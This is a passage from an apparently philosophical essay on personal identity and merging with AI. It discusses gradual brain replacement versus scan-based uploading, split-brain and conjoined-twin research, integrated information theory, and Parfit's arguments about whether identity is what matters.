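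Weber also assumes that a person needs a continuing brain, or something that has gradually developed out of one. Many psychological theorists agree. Others say that any reliable cause of the later mental states is enough, including a scan, and Weber gives them little reason to change their minds. Weber accepts that there may be borderline rates at which it is indeterminate whether the patient survives. This seems impossible when people imagine their own case, because nobody can imagine half-having an experience. Weber suggests that this limit on imagination doesn't show that borderline survival is impossible.

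The most famous example of slow replacement is the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until none of the originals remain. Most people say it is still the same ship, and that a duplicate built from scratch would not be. Chalmers thinks the best reply for someone who rejects instant uploading is that the intermediate stages carry identity from the old ship to the renovated one. But he is wary of drawing conclusions about people from ships. Whether to call the renovated ship the same one may be a choice about how to use words, but Ruth's question about whether she will wake up does not seem to be.

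Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, objects to calling gradual replacement "uploading". Replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit is not a slow way of faxing it, because nobody receives a copy. Replacing the parts of a person's brain doesn't send anything anywhere either, so surviving it is no evidence that the person could survive transmission to a computer. Goldwater thinks that only abstract things can survive transmission. A novel survives as long as any copy does, but a painting is lost when its canvas burns, even if good photographs of it remain. If minds are like novels, one person could have many equally genuine instances, which most theories of personal identity don't allow.

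Weber regards the complaint about the word "uploading" as merely verbal, but the distinction behind it is useful, even if it is less clear-cut than Goldwater suggests. In one version of gradual replacement that Chalmers describes, each device sends its neuron's work by radio to an outside computer. The brain keeps running throughout, as in Dave's case, and nobody makes a copy, but by the end most of the thinking happens in the outside computer.

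### Two kinds of pessimist

Eric Olson, a leading defender of the view that people are living organisms, dismisses the compromise. According to Weber, Olson wrote in 2017 that he doubted anyone believed in gradual uploading but not the all-at-once kind. Yet Weber takes the point about immanent causation largely from Olson, who argued that something exactly like your cat tomorrow would not be your cat unless today's cat had helped to cause it in the right way. Weber also points out that the usual organism view seems to treat the two procedures differently, since a scan that destroys the whole body kills the organism, whereas gradual replacement of the brain may leave the rest of it alive. This would be little comfort to Ruth, because on the organism view she could also survive with no mental life at all.

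In her Nautilus extract, Schneider argues against "patternism", the view that a person is the computational pattern her brain runs. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts for years while the water constantly changes. Schneider replies with the plot of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to get up from the scanner cured, but he is still ill, while the android has his pattern and no tumour. If having the same pattern were enough to make someone Jake, both of them would be Jake.

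Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person trace a continuous path through space and time. The man on the scanner bed traces such a path and the android doesn't, so Jake is the man on the bed, who is still ill. She concludes that uploading would replace customers rather than preserve them, and could even kill them. Her argument is convincing for scans, at least when the original survives. It is much less convincing for Ruth's operations, since her brain stays in her head throughout. Schneider's other warning is more relevant to Ruth. She says that even if chips support consciousness, a person who enhances herself radically may no longer exist after too many changes, and may never know it.

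### When the new parts are better

Every argument so far has assumed that the artificial parts do exactly what the old ones did. Dave's operations seem harmless largely because his mind doesn't change. But few people who want to merge with AI want to stay as they are. Suppose Ruth's surgeons can already copy her brain tissue and now start to improve on it. One new part gives her perfect recall, another lets her follow six conversations at once, and a third weighs risks far better than she did.

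Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives even if their cognitive system ends up with a wholly different design, provided the change happens one component at a time and there is "reasonable psychological continuity" between each stage and the next. He doesn't say how much continuity counts as reasonable.

On a psychological theory of identity, if each stage is strongly connected to the one before, Ruth at the end could be the same person as Ruth at the beginning, just as the old woman was the student who paid the library fine.

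The condition also gives Ruth a reason to go slowly that doesn't depend on Weber's argument. Wiley and Koene compare procedures that preserve the patient's mind, so the patient wakes up with the same memories and desires at any speed. This is no longer true when the new parts are improvements. If the surgeons made all the improvements in one night, the woman who woke up might have too little in common with the Ruth who fell asleep to count as continuous with her, even though twenty years of small steps could have led to exactly the same mind. So someone who thinks the speed of copying is irrelevant can still think the speed of enhancement determines whether the person survives.

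But many small changes can add up to almost any large one. Wiley and Koene describe a series of cases that Parfit developed from an example by Bernard Williams. The first case is an ordinary person. In each later case she has lost a few more of her own memories and gained a few of somebody else's, until in the last case she has only the other person's. Each case is very similar to the next. If stage-by-stage continuity were enough for survival, Ruth could survive a course of operations that left her with the memories and character of the man who runs the chain of vets she despised. Some people will accept this, but most will suspect that survival requires something more.

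The missing element may be the source of the changes. A child grows into a very different adult, but partly because of what she has noticed, enjoyed and decided. In Parfit's series, the new memories come from outside, and nothing in the mind that receives them helps to produce them. Weber does not discuss enhancement, but the idea of immanent causation extends to it naturally. Ruth's later thoughts should come mostly from her earlier ones, and she should have time to integrate each new ability before she gets the next. This would presumably take much longer than it takes a chip to start exchanging signals with its neighbours. Learning to live with perfect recall of a quarrel with one's sister, for example, might take years.

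Even with that addition, the condition protects the person's identity but not her values. It compares each stage only with the one before, so slight changes in what Ruth cares about can add up. She could pass every monthly review and still end up wanting things that would have appalled her at fifty. Improved parts also make it less certain that she stays conscious, since the argument from fading qualia applies only to parts that preserve function exactly. Her own word would settle very little, because a woman with all of Ruth's memories would sincerely say that she was Ruth whether or not Schneider's fear had come true.

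### What people expect

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to survive. Chalmers reports that 34 per cent of the 931 professional philosophers in the 2009 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. Among supporters of a psychological view, 67 per cent chose survival, compared with 12 per cent of those who held a biological view.

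In the 2020 survey, 40 per cent chose death for the teletransporter and 35 per cent survival. Death overtook survival mostly because the survey included a broader group of respondents than the earlier one. Among comparable departments, survival stayed at about 36 per cent while death rose from 31 to 34. The 2020 survey also asked about mind uploading, which it described as the replacement of a brain by a digital emulation, and 54 per cent leaned towards death and 28 per cent towards survival. The question did not distinguish gradual replacement from scanning, so we cannot tell how many philosophers would accept Ruth's operations but refuse Dave's scan.

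People who work on preserving brains are more hopeful. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Sixteen of them (73 per cent) at least leaned towards thinking that an ideal whole brain emulation would be a genuine revival, and five (23 per cent) leaned the other way. The group is tiny and its field appeals to optimists, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would stay enthusiastic, while one of a sceptic would be upset to learn what it was. Chalmers predicts that doubts will come to seem faintly ridiculous once people have friends with replaced brains who insist that they are still themselves. He may be right, but the friends would insist on this whether or not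 it was true.

Nobody is close to offering gradual replacement or scan-and-copy uploading for a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as an emulation only if it reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour. A chatbot trained on someone's diary does not qualify, since it would probably invent an answer about a childhood memory that the diary left out. By September 2025, researchers had mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains and were checking maps of larval zebrafish brains. The cost of tracing a neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for the zebrafish. At that price a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Nobody had recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's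 brain at once. Some simulations had approached the size of a human brain, but only with greatly simplified neurons. To map the wiring, researchers have to fix a dead brain with chemicals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, so this work is leading towards scan-and-copy uploading. The gradual replacement that Chalmers considers safest would need a different technology.

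## When two processors form one mind: split brains and conjoined brains

Gradual replacement starts and ends with one brain, but people who talk of merging with AI often mean joining a working brain to a second system that keeps working alongside it. If the two exchange signals continuously, so that each changes what the other does next, they form a coupling. Ruth's implant could be the start of one. With a much richer link, it might become hard to say whether Ruth was using a machine, was sharing her skull with another mind, or had become part of a new mind.

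Nobody has built a link that rich. But surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of some patients' brains, and two Canadian sisters were born with a connection between their brains that may be unique. These cases are the best available evidence on how much connection two systems need to become one subject.

### The classic experiments

The corpus callosum is a band of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's left and right hemispheres. Surgeons occasionally cut it to treat severe epilepsy that drugs fail to control. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga, then his graduate student, worked out how to test each hemisphere of these "split-brain" patients separately.

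A person's right hemisphere first receives what she sees to the left of where she is looking, and it controls her left hand. Her left hemisphere first receives what she sees to the right, and it controls her right hand and, in most people, speech. Brincat and Miller (2025) point out that a bias towards the opposite side persists even at the highest levels of the cortex. People don't notice it because their eyes keep moving and the corpus callosum passes information between the hemispheres. Sperry and Gazzaniga flashed pictures too briefly for a split-brain patient's eyes to move.

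A patient could name a picture that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, she said she had seen nothing, yet she could pick out the matching object with her left hand. Touch gives similar results. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) quotes the psychologist Michael Miller describing a patient who closes her eyes and takes a comb in her left hand. She can't name it, but if asked to use it, she runs it through her hair.

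Some demonstrations look very much like two minds in one head. One patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and couldn't explain why. Another patient, J.W., received the word "hot" in one hemisphere and "dog" in the other. He drew a fire with his left hand and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog.

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients seem ordinary and say they feel unchanged. In *Split-Brain*, a joint review by researchers who disagree about these patients, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) report that some information still passes between the hemispheres. Patients can say whether two sloping lines would meet even when the lines are on opposite sides of their visual field, and they can use either hand, or speech, to report where a flash appeared.

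### One perceiver or two

In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), Pinto, Neville and colleagues tested two patients more systematically, varying where a stimulus appeared and whether the patient responded with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud. The kind of response made no difference. If each hemisphere had its own perceiver, the patients should have done well only when the hemisphere that received the stimulus also controlled the response. Neither patient could compare objects on opposite sides of their visual field, but both could detect, locate and recognise objects anywhere in it at rates well above chance. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious perceiver.

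Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, think two minds could produce the same results by giving each other cues. A patient, L.B., could name digits from 2 to 9 that only his right hemisphere had received, but larger digits took him longer. He said he counted under his breath until one "stood out". An observer might miss subtler cues, such as a slight eye movement. Each hemisphere may also control the hand on its own side well enough for simple pointing, and surgeons leave intact some deep connections that might carry crude information about location.

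Pinto, Villa and colleagues reply in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) that patients have little reason to develop elaborate cues, because in daily life they can just turn their heads. They estimate that a cue carries about one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, and most of their tasks needed more. The two sides also disagree about what the 2017 results show, and so about what needs explaining. Volz and colleagues say that information about an object's location crossed between the hemispheres, but not information about what the object was. Pinto and his colleagues say that both crossed.

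The best evidence that split-brain patients have two minds may be a search task that Volz and colleagues cite. The patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was spread across both sides of their visual field, while healthy people were no faster. This suggests that each hemisphere ran its own search at the same time, but not necessarily that each was separately conscious.

In the 2023 experiments, a patient called DDC judged whether two shapes were the same. With one shape on each side, he did no better than chance but was highly confident on 52 per cent of trials. With both shapes on one side, he did better than chance but was highly confident on only 21 per cent. Pinto and colleagues suggest that DDC's conscious processing is unified even though the automatic merging of the two sides has broken down, but they accept that he may lack insight into his deficit. On either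 explanation, a person can sincerely report a seamless view when his brain can't compare the two halves of that view, so a similar report from someone coupled to a machine would prove little about whether the two were integrated.

The 2020 joint review concluded that the evidence could not settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. Abstracts in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026) show that researchers were still divided in March 2026. De Haan defended a single mind, while Miller reported that some new German patients had repeated Pinto's task and shown no sign of unified control. Both could be right about their own patients. The patients in the 2017 study had surgery many years before testing, whereas the German patients with complete cuts in the study described below had it between six months and three years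 before. The longer interval could have given the 2017 patients time to learn to give cues, or for other routes through the brain to grow or strengthen.

### The last centimetre

One of the German patients, known as BT, was supposed to have his whole callosum cut. The surgeon stopped early because an artery was becoming congested, and left about a centimetre of fibres at the back, in the splenium. Anatomists associate the splenium mainly with vision, so researchers expected BT to be able to combine what he saw on his left and right, but not what he felt with his two hands.

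*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) reports brain scans of BT and five other adults. *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025) gives the details. Four of the patients had no callosal fibres left, one had about 62 per cent, and BT had about 10 per cent. The team measured blood flow in each patient's brain at rest to find regions whose activity rose and fell together, then compared the results with scans of 100 healthy adults. In the four patients with complete cuts, networks that normally span both hemispheres were largely confined to one, and the overall rhythms of the hemispheres were out of step. The scans of the two patients with partial cuts looked almost the same as those of healthy people. BT's networks for attention and higher-order thought worked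 across both hemispheres, even though the surgeon had cut the fibres that were supposed to connect them.

The patients also took simple bedside tests. The four with complete cuts showed the classic disconnection, and the two with partial cuts did not. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, give BT's scores alongside those of three patients with complete cuts.

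| Task that needs both hemispheres | BT | Patients with complete cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers the experimenter is holding up on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5; 0 of 3 |
| Say whether the numbers of fingers on the two sides match | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Show on one hand where the experimenter touched the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8; 4 of 30; 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5; 0 of 1; 1 of 5 |

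The patients with complete cuts did well when a task needed only one hemisphere. One woman located all 26 touches when she could respond with the hand the experimenter had touched. But when the experimenter put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she insisted she felt nothing.

BT's case refutes the claim that each function always needs its own section of the callosum, but it doesn't show that a centimetre is enough for everybody. Researchers first tested him almost six years after his operation, so he may have had early symptoms that faded as his brain developed new routes. Some earlier patients with only the splenium left showed partial disconnection, but doctors had tested them within months of surgery. Another, J.K.N., may have kept a smaller piece.

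The position of the surviving fibres also matters, because it determines which areas they connect. Gazzaniga (1988), in *Interhemispheric Integration*, described a woman whose surgeon had cut the back half of her callosum. She could no longer name objects in her left hand, although she had kept far more fibres than BT.

A scan also can't show that two hemispheres share experiences. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) found that activity in disconnected hemispheres became more synchronised when patients watched a film, presumably because both hemispheres received the same sights and sounds. The brain activity of two strangers in a cinema might also synchronise. BT's scans avoid this problem, since he wasn't watching anything, but a synchronised brain region may not be conscious at all. *Hemispherotomy leads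 to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025) concerns patients whose damaged hemisphere was surgically disconnected from the rest of the brain. The isolated hemisphere keeps its usual networks on this kind of scan, but its electrical activity resembles deep sleep.

### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in October 2006, are conjoined at the head. A thin band of tissue connects one sister's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus, deep in the brain, relays information from nearly all the senses and plays a large part in pain. Most of what the public knows about the sisters comes from newspaper articles and from films made when they were children. In *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, Cochrane (2020) regrets that nobody had published a thorough scientific report on them.

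The nearest thing to clinical evidence is a set of brain scans that one of the documentaries describes. According to the film, Tatiana's brain processes signals from Krista's right arm as well as from three of her own limbs, and Krista's brain does the same with Tatiana's left leg. The film doesn't specify whether the signals concern movement, sensation or both. Journalists and film-makers also report that Tatiana can tell what Krista is looking at while her own eyes are covered. Their mother says she has never seen one of them happy without the other. The sisters have said they can talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests they could demonstrate this by silently agreeing on a number between one and a thousand and saying it at the same moment. Whether to take such a test would be up to the sisters.

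Everyone who knows Tatiana and Krista regards them as two people. They have different personalities and sometimes quarrel, and one can sleep while the other is awake. Tatiana likes ketchup, but Krista can taste it when Tatiana eats it and has tried to stop her.

Cochrane argues that the sisters probably share some token experiences, meaning that a single pain, for example, can belong to both of them. Two people with flu have the same type of headache, but each has her own. The rest of the sisters' experience can differ, so one might hear a shared note as part of a major chord while the other hears it as part of a minor chord.

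Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious. Cochrane infers from this that each feature of an experience is located wherever the brain processes that feature, and that the brain doesn't usually make a second copy. Much of the processing of pain happens in the thalamus or before it, so when Tatiana feels an injury to Krista's arm, her brain is using processing in Krista's brain. If that processing is conscious, one pain is part of two people's experience.

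On the rival reading, each sister only receives signals from the other, and her own brain turns them into a separate experience. Cochrane admits that neither behaviour nor the sisters' reports could rule this out. A near-perfect copy of a pain would produce the same cry as a shared one. In principle, scientists could try to change one sister's pain without changing the other's, but they don't have the means, and the procedure would be invasive.

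Many theorists think that activity in the thalamus becomes conscious only by interacting with a much larger part of the brain, most of which the sisters don't share. Cochrane replies that this wider interaction may make a pain conscious without being where the pain is. That is possible, but it makes his conclusion depend on a disputed way of dividing up an experience. In one of the films, Krista says that she felt her sister's fall from a sledge but that it didn't hurt, which would be unsurprising if her own brain had to supply the part that hurts. Cochrane has shown that the sisters could coherently share a pain, but saying that they "probably" do seems too strong.

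### How many minds

Some of the dispute about split brains comes from confusing two kinds of unity. *Access unity* means a person can use two pieces of information together when speaking or deciding what to do. *Phenomenal unity* means there is something it is like to have two experiences together. Split-brain patients clearly lose some access unity. The philosopher Tim Bayne thinks they still have a single stream of consciousness, while Michael Tye thinks they have two. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* argues that at least some patients' experiences are disunified.

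Thomas Nagel concluded in 1971 that a split-brain patient has no whole number of minds. He thought the patients were too well integrated in ordinary life to have two, but that experiments showed too much division for there to be only one. He also could not believe that a second mind came into existence whenever an experimenter flashed a picture. He suspected that the idea of a single mind might not fit other people either.

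Suppose a split-brain patient is anxious while one hemisphere sees a key and the other sees a ring. According to supporters of partial unity, he might experience the anxiety together with the key, and also together with the ring, without experiencing the key and the ring together. Critics object that nobody can imagine what this would be like. Elizabeth Schechter has answered that nobody can imagine having two streams of consciousness either. A more serious difficulty is that the patient might have two separate feelings of anxiety, one for each hemisphere. No available test distinguishes one shared feeling from two matching ones, and the same problem arises between two people in the case of the Hogan twins.

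Integrated information theory, by contrast, implies a definite answer. It uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how far a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. In an ordinary brain, Φ is higher for the two hemispheres together than for either alone, so there is one mind. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who defends the theory, points out that as a surgeon cuts the callosum, Φ for the whole will at some point fall below Φ for one of the halves. At that point, cutting a few more fibres turns one mind into two. In the model in Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), a third system, which includes both hemispheres and their common inputs, also remains after the cut, but its Φ is very low.

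If someone could reverse the split-brain operation, two minds would abruptly become one as the connection grew. It follows that two people whose brains were joined fibre by fibre would remain two minds until adding one particular fibre ended both and created a new one. The Hogan sisters, who are conjoined twins with linked brains, would still be two minds, with no experiences in common.

Koch considers BT good evidence for the theory, but nobody has calculated Φ for a whole human brain. The scanned patients also had either no callosal fibres or at least a centimetre of them, so nobody has observed the supposed jump. Bekir and colleagues suggest a more ordinary threshold, a minimum number of fibres that a brain needs to reorganise itself. J.K.N.'s loss of some abilities but not others is also easier to explain if connection comes in degrees. Koch could reply that a mind may split suddenly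 even if behaviour changes gradually.

### Joining a brain to an AI

A brain and an AI coupled to it would have much less in common than the hemispheres or brains in these cases. Two hemispheres grow up together in one body, and a split-brain patient's hemispheres formed their memories while they were still connected. Both hemispheres also still receive signals from the same parts of the brain that control waking and mood. The Hogan sisters' brains have been adapting to each other since before birth. Cochrane thinks ordinary adults could come to share consciousness after adjusting for long enough. BT's case gives this some support, since his brain seems to have reorganised in adulthood, but it did so using fibres that had always been there.

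Existing devices are also far too crude. If BT kept about a tenth of his callosum, he has roughly 20 million fibres. Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes. Links between people's brains carry much less. In BrainNet, a University of Washington experiment published in 2019, three people played a simplified Tetris together. Two of them could see where the falling block had to fit, and electrodes on their scalps picked up whether they wanted to turn it. The third controlled the block but couldn't see the gap. A magnetic coil stimulated this player's visual cortex, producing a flash of light for "turn" and no flash for "don't". Five groups averaged 81 per cent accuracy. Each signal carried a single bit, which the receiver had to interpret like any other sensory cue. The experiment didn't let one person's brain use another's processing directly, which Cochrane thinks sharing requires.

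More bandwidth might not be enough. In Neuroscience News' *Split Brain Does Not Lead to Split Consciousness*, Pinto estimates that disconnected hemispheres exchange perhaps one bit per second. Two people in conversation exchange more than that without becoming one mind, so if he is right that a split-brain patient still has one consciousness, something other than the amount of information must unify it. The common body and the deep brain structures are obvious candidates, and an AI would share neither with Ruth unless engineers found a way to connect it to them.

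The AI might also have no experience to contribute, if the doubts about artificial materials are correct. Ruth could then think with it without her consciousness extending into it, since her own brain already does much work that she never experiences. So an AI could become part of her thinking, and perhaps even come to direct it, without there being a second mind or a merged one. Defenders of integrated information theory would expect something like this for present computers, because they hold that conventional chips have very low Φ whatever program they run.

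In *From Biological to Artificial Consciousness* (2022), the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposes testing whether a machine can be conscious by joining an artificial hemisphere to a biological one, through dense arrays of electrodes placed in the cut corpus callosum. The artificial hemisphere would handle half of the visual field. If the person experienced both halves as one continuous scene, Watanabe would conclude that the machine supported consciousness. He also proposes using the link for uploading. Memories would pass gradually into the artificial hemisphere, and the person would carry on after the biological one died, much as some people do after losing a hemisphere to surgery.

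The test has an advantage over asking a machine whether it is conscious, because a human would be reporting on her own experience. But Schwitzgebel's objection to the chip test applies here too. The biological hemisphere might receive enough information through the link to report a complete scene even if the machine experienced nothing. Watanabe tries to reduce this risk by having the link carry only the kind of signals that natural callosal fibres carry, which would stop engineers from sending the speaking hemisphere a finished description. The restriction wouldn't show, however, that the signals came from something conscious. A confident report wouldn't show it either, since DDC was most confident about a view that his brain could not put together.

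## Whether identity, psychological continuity or values are what matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the split-brain experiments showed one stream of consciousness dividing into two. He then asked what would happen if the two halves of a person's brain ended up in separate bodies, and concluded that the original person would no longer exist and that this would hardly matter. If he was right, Ruth may be worrying about the wrong thing when she asks whether the woman who wakes after her last operation will be her.

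### Double survival

David Wiggins invented the case in 1967, and *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* (Parfit, 1984) gives the fullest version of the argument. Parfit imagines having two brothers whose bodies are very like his own. Surgeons divide his brain and transplant half into each brother. Both people who wake up have Parfit's character, seem to remember his life and believe they are him. Parfit assumes that each half of his brain can do everything the whole did, and admits that the operation will probably never be possible.

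He considers whether he survives as neither person, as one, as the other, or as both.

It is hard to accept that Parfit survives as neither brother. Most people agree that he would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into a brother's body, and real patients have survived the destruction of half their brains. So he should survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. If the second transplant also works, his relation to the first brother is unchanged, so it would be odd if the extra success killed him. But he can't survive as only one of the two, because the halves are exactly alike and nothing could make him one brother rather than the other. The claim that he survives as both faces the same objection as the claim that BioDave and DigiDave are both Dave. The brothers might live at opposite ends of the Earth and years later play tennis without recognising each other,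 and if both were Parfit, a single person would be playing on both sides of the net.

Parfit concludes that it is an empty question whether he is either of the two people who result from the operation. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, someone who knew every detail could still have asked which of the new parties was the old one, but there was nothing left to find out. If he has to choose a description, Parfit prefers to say that neither person is him. But he thinks it would be irrational to regard the operation as nearly as bad as death. He compares this to refusing a drug that doubles your lifespan because you think taking it would kill you. The difference is that after the operation, the extra years run at the same time, in two lives.

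What each brother inherits is relation R, which Parfit defines as psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. (He thinks any cause will do.) Personal identity is relation R plus uniqueness:

PI = R + U

Here U is the fact that R holds between the earlier person and only one later person. If a surgeon drops and destroys the second half of the brain, this formula implies that Parfit wakes up in the first brother's body, whereas he would have woken up in neither body if both transplants had succeeded. If identity were what mattered, the accident would have saved his life. Parfit finds it much more plausible that his prospects depend on his relation to the first brother, which is the same either way. So nearly all the value of identity comes from R, though U may add a little. If Parfit's greatest wish is to write a certain book, for example, there is no point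 in two people writing it. But if he wants to be both a novelist and a philosopher, dividing would let him have both careers.

In an earlier paper, *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit also imagines two people fusing into one, which is closer to what people who want to merge with AI have in mind. One hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative. The resulting person is indifferent to red hair and is a floating voter. Parfit thinks only the very self-satisfied would regard such changes as death, and he compares choosing a partner for fusion to choosing a spouse. But the desires in his example cancel out because they are equally strong. A person who fused with an AI whose preferences were much stronger than hers might keep few of her own.

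In the same paper, Parfit suggests that connectedness matters more to survival than continuity does. He imagines beings that reproduce by dividing. Each is as close to its immediate offspring as he is to himself tomorrow, but as distant from its remote descendants as he is from his great-great-grandson. If he is right, Ruth should find little comfort in a chain of small changes that would leave her continuous with the woman at the end.

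### Defences of identity

Someone who believes in souls, or in some other further fact about identity, can say that one of the brothers really is Parfit. Parfit agrees that identity could matter if such a fact existed. But nobody could discover which brother was Parfit, including the brothers themselves, since both would be equally sure of being him. Parfit also cites split-brain patients as evidence that whatever carries our mental life can be divided. That evidence is weaker than he thought, because the dispute about those patients is still unresolved.

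David Lewis tried to show that Parfit's view and common sense agree. He held that there were two people all along, who shared a body until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Parfit objected that one of the two might die soon afterwards. That man wanted to survive and didn't, even though relation R connects his earlier self to the brother who lives on. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that before the operation neither man could want his own survival in particular, since the two shared every thought. They could only wish on behalf of both, either that at least one should survive or that both should. Lewis thinks the weaker wish, which came true, is the one that counts, since otherwise even the brother who lives on would have been disappointed. This seems right about the case, but it gives up much of what Lewis set out to defend,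 because someone who is satisfied as long as one of the pair survives is already treating his own identity as unimportant.

Ernest Sosa and Mark Johnston think Parfit reasons in the wrong direction. Sosa imagines a man who loves cubes but doesn't care about square-faced, six-sided solids. When he learns that they are the same thing, he should start valuing the solids, and needn't stop valuing cubes. Similarly, people who learn that identity is just non-branching continuity should start valuing that continuity. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, answers with the example of someone who values amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns that it is only violet quartz, she can reasonably lose interest.

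The right comparison depends on why a person wants to survive. If Ruth wants to wake up because she thinks she is something over and above her body and mind, Parfit's theory is like the news about amethyst. But if she wants to wake up to make peace with her sister, the theory gives her no obvious reason to stop wanting that.

Johnston accepts that a person about to divide should care about both successors. He thinks this reasonably extends ordinary self-concern to a bizarre case, and denies that it shows identity to be unimportant in ordinary life. This is the most persuasive of the three defences. Identity and relation R nearly always go together in ordinary life, so how people should feel about a case that never happens is weak evidence about which of the two they care about.

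### Weir's dilemma

Transhumanists hope that technology will let people outgrow human limits and eventually become "posthuman", perhaps with wholly artificial brains. Weir argues that their usual case for this depends on two incompatible theories of identity. Transhumanists say people should want to become posthuman because they will escape death and live far better lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written that it is morally urgent to save the 150,000 people who die every day without access to the technology. That reason depends on the intuitive view, on which survival is a deep, all-or-nothing fact. But to explain how anyone could survive the replacement of their brain, transhumanists say that a person is a pattern of memories, values and attitudes, which will continue. That is a reductive view, and if Parfit is right, survival in this sense matters much less than survival on the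 intuitive view.

A transhumanist could keep the reductive view and insist that survival still matters. Weir replies that Johnston's defence won't help, since transhumanists are planning the sort of bizarre case in which Johnston agrees with Parfit. That is a good reply to someone who might be uploaded to two computers, but Ruth's brain never branches. Weir has another argument that does apply to her. If survival consists in continuity, somebody has to decide how much continuity is enough, and nothing important can depend on a partly arbitrary decision. This argument is weaker than it seems, because it matters a great deal whether a patient is healthy or dying, even though there is no exact point at which a convalescent becomes healthy. Parfit could answer that the amount of continuity is then what matters, but Ruth could accept this and still have a strong reason to want a lot of it.

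Another option is to keep the intuitive view and argue that people would survive brain replacement anyway. One could support this with Chalmers's argument about Dave, whose surgeons replace 1 per cent of his brain each month. Weir objects that he could probably survive having 1 per cent of his own brain replaced with a Lego brick, but that it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, do the neurons' work, but on the intuitive view nobody is entitled to assume that the person survives if that work continues. Some transhumanists expect a superintelligent AI to settle the matter, but Weir points out that computing power can't settle it without data about where souls go. He advises believers in the intuitive view to prefer the mildest enhancements. This is sensible as caution, but they have no data about souls in ordinary life either,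 and take it on trust that they survive a night's sleep.

Finally, transhumanists could value psychological continuity for its own sake and stop promising survival. Bostrom has suggested that people might be satisfied if some parts of themselves flourished, even in someone who no longer counted as the same person. Weir doubts that many would want this, and says he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. He adds that anyone who did want it should choose enhancements that change as little as possible, since every change weakens the continuity. But that follows only if all psychological connections count equally. Someone who cared mainly about her values could accept perfect recall, a faster mind and a new body, as long as her values still guided how she used them.

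Weir's dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who promises customers eternal life based on a theory that makes survival shallow. It is less of a problem for Ruth, who wants to avoid dying of a brain disease and may not need survival to be deep. Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, suggests that the problem comes from assuming that identity and change are incompatible. If organisms are processes rather than things, they persist by changing. But this wouldn't make artificial brains any safer. Living things generate, organise and regulate themselves, and Coseru finds it hard to imagine machines doing the same while they depend on factories and power grids.

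### The young Russian

Another of Parfit's examples concerns whether values deserve special treatment. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks her as "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks for her consent. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her from it.

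When Parfit talks of the middle-aged man's earlier and later selves, he means that some important connections between them have become weak, not that the man is numerically a different person. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that taking this idea seriously causes chaos. If the older self is separate enough that he can't release his wife from her promise, the younger self had no right to give away land that the older one would inherit. The wife probably has a new self too after twenty years, so perhaps the promise doesn't bind her, and perhaps she isn't even his wife, since the self she married has gone. Beck also points out that the husband still has many of his old memories, projects and character traits, and that his wife made her promise to the whole man, not just to the socialist in him.

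These are good reasons not to treat selves as the parties to promises, but they don't show that the young man was wrong to be afraid. He wants the peasants to have the land, and the person most likely to stop that is himself in twenty years. It is less clear that he should call his older self corrupted, since the older man may have changed his mind because he learned something.

### Four combinations

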